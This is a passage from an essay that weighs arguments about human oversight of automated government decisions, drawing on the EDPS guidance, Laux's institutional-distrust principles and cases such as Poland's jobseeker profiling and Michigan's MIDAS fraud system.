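| Accountability | A doctor answers for the final diagnosis |
| Stand-in | An agency names a reviewer to show it has done something about the risk |
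| Friction | A trader has to approve each automated trade, which slows trading down |
| Warm body | A rule keeps a worker in a job that software could do |
| Interface | A clerk helps people deal with the system |

One person can have several of these roles, and some of them conflict. A reviewer meant to slow a system down is supposed to cause delay, which would be a failure in someone hired to make the system more efficient. The term "moral crumple zone" describes a person who is held accountable for a result without the power to change it.

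This is a partial reply to Green. Evidence that officials miss errors doesn't show that they fail to give reasons or treat people with respect. A benefit office could let every refused applicant talk to someone, and keep that rule even if the conversations seldom changed a decision. It would still have to be honest with applicants about how seldom that happens, since those who expect a real second look would feel cheated.

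Crootof and colleagues don't defend most existing policies, however. They say regulators often deploy people "sloppily" and rarely specify what those people are for, so it's impossible to tell whether adding them achieved anything. They suspect that many humans in the loop are currently stand-ins, which comes close to accusing lawmakers of humanwashing.

They also describe the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they notice that an algorithm lacks some ability, add a person who has it, and expect to get the best of both. But the combination creates new problems. In 2017 the American destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with another ship, killing ten sailors. Its new navigation system let crew members transfer the steering between stations without realising it, and used very small type to show which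 station was in control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

Crootof and colleagues therefore want the law to regulate the person and the machine as one system, including the screens, the training and the organisation around them. They leave open which decisions should involve a person at all, partly because the three disagree.

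### Institutions that distrust the overseer

The European Data Protection Supervisor, the data-protection authority for the EU's own institutions, sets out 12 mistaken assumptions about oversight in its practical guide *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Some concern the technology, such as the belief that a system will hand control to a person when it meets an unusual case. Others concern people, including the beliefs that overseers know what to do, are able to do it and want to do it.

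An overseer who is allowed to override a system may not be able to do so in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers were allowed to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from their own superiors.

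Another assumption is that oversight can make up for a defective system. EDPS largely agrees with Green on this point. It warns that relying on people as the last line of defence can legitimise bad systems, and calls for institutional review, such as public evaluation and approval, before organisations use a system. It gives more space than Green does to improving human review.

The paper's practical measures include outside audits of how much overseers rely on the system. One such audit examined a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence and found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show whether the police were right to agree.

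When there are too many decisions to review, an organisation can check a sample, but the EDPS warns that this usually finds errors after they have taken effect and leaves everyone outside the sample unprotected. For critical decisions, it suggests a second reviewer, who may or may not see the first reviewer's conclusion. People affected by the decisions should also have a clear way to appeal and report problems.

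The paper's advice on explanations is harder to follow. It lists the belief that explanations improve oversight among the mistaken assumptions, yet it also recommends making decisions explainable. It acknowledges the tension and advises balance, but an organisation would still have to test whether a given explanation helps its own reviewers.

EDPS also summarises a 2023 proposal by Johann Laux, who starts from the idea that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Voters don't assume that a minister is honest, so they have elections, courts and a free press. Laux would treat overseers the same way, and offers six principles:

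1. Organisations justify in detail why they need the system.
2. Overseers, such as auditors and review panels, serve limited terms or rotate.
3. Several people or bodies share decisions about oversight.
4. Each overseeing institution has a narrow mandate.
5. People can challenge the oversight in court.
6. Organisations disclose how the oversight works and how well it performs in tests.

Courts and outside auditors can usefully check overseers without being wiser than they are, because they have different interests, more time, and no manager telling them to clear a backlog. This responds to the worry that someone would then have to check the courts and auditors too.

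Some of the principles would have helped more than others in Poland. Rotating the advisers would have achieved little, because each new one would have had the same manager. Publishing how often advisers changed a result might have exposed the problem, and a jobseeker's lawsuit might have ended it. The EDPS cites a study indicating that institutional distrust may not work when an organisation's own norms are biased, and Laux doesn't claim that institutional distrust would make AI systems risk-free.

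### Which steps of the argument survive

Green's first step is broadly right about the policies in the survey, although some also aim to protect dignity or let people contest a decision. It fits the EU's AI Act less well, because the Act combines oversight with other safeguards. Green also found no policy that required tests of people and algorithms together before use. Microsoft's internal standard now requires something like this, and the draft European standard covers testing for automation bias.

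The second step is reasonable as a starting assumption but too strong as a general rule. The clinicians reading knee scans improved on an AI system's results, while biased advice still swayed the recruiters and bankers. An organisation that hasn't tested its reviewers has no good reason to assume they will perform like the clinicians.

The third step is plausible, but it is the hardest to prove. Green shows that courts and agencies point to human discretion when they defend disputed tools, but not that they would have given up the tools without it. Michigan automated its fraud findings without first adding a human reviewer to make the system seem legitimate. Abolishing oversight requirements might therefore produce the same flawed systems with fewer people monitoring them.

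The fourth step holds in Detroit and, with qualifications, in Tempe, but the Therac-25 case shows that it isn't inevitable. A law that makes leaders record why they adopted a system would help investigators trace responsibility to those leaders, whether or not a person also reviews each decision.

### Done badly, or impossible

In most of the failures cited in this debate, people were doing oversight under bad conditions. The Polish advisers had too much work and hostile managers. Robodebt was an Australian scheme that demanded repayment of supposed welfare debts from 2016 to 2019, and its staff worked to targets that rewarded them for the number of notices they sent. These cases can't show what a trained reviewer with enough time would achieve.

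Green also gives a reason to think that some oversight can't work under any conditions. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the agency's staff, then asks the same staff to judge the algorithm's predictions. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task" in 1983, and Green adds that judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

This argument is persuasive when the reviewer has only the facts that the algorithm has already used, as the recruiters and bankers did, but much less so when the reviewer can find out something new. A housing official who can't predict anything better than a computer could still discover, with a phone and an hour, that it has misidentified an applicant.

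Reviewers can probably still catch factual mistakes as AI predictions improve, because even a very accurate system will go wrong if someone gives it the wrong person's file.

### When nobody reviews at all

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. The system flagged people, sent them questionnaires and charged them with fraud. If they didn't reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all with no person involved. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case.

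At these rates, 1,000 accusations would include 930 false ones without a reviewer and 440 with one. The comparison isn't an experiment, and the reviewers may have handled different kinds of cases. Still, it is hard to conclude from these figures that the reviewers were useless, or to call a process safe when 440 of every 1,000 accusations are false. The state eventually reversed about 44,000 cases and refunded $21 million. To settle a lawsuit, it agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

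Green's approach would also have required the state to test MIDAS before using it, and a tool with anything like this error rate should have failed. Testing would have protected far more people than a reviewer could, because it would have prevented the accusations from being sent.

Testing can't prevent every false accusation. Even a system that wrongly accuses only 2% of people will wrongly accuse 20 in every 1,000. If nobody reviews the cases, those 20 people need some other protection. Michigan could have, by default, phoned people who didn't respond or sent them a second letter, and taken no money until it had made contact with them. It could also have regularly audited a sample of findings against the underlying records.

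The state could also have relied on appeals, which cost less because staff look only at the cases people dispute. But MIDAS often sent its questionnaires to online mailboxes that people no longer checked. Some of them would have learned of the fraud accusation only when part of their pay was missing.
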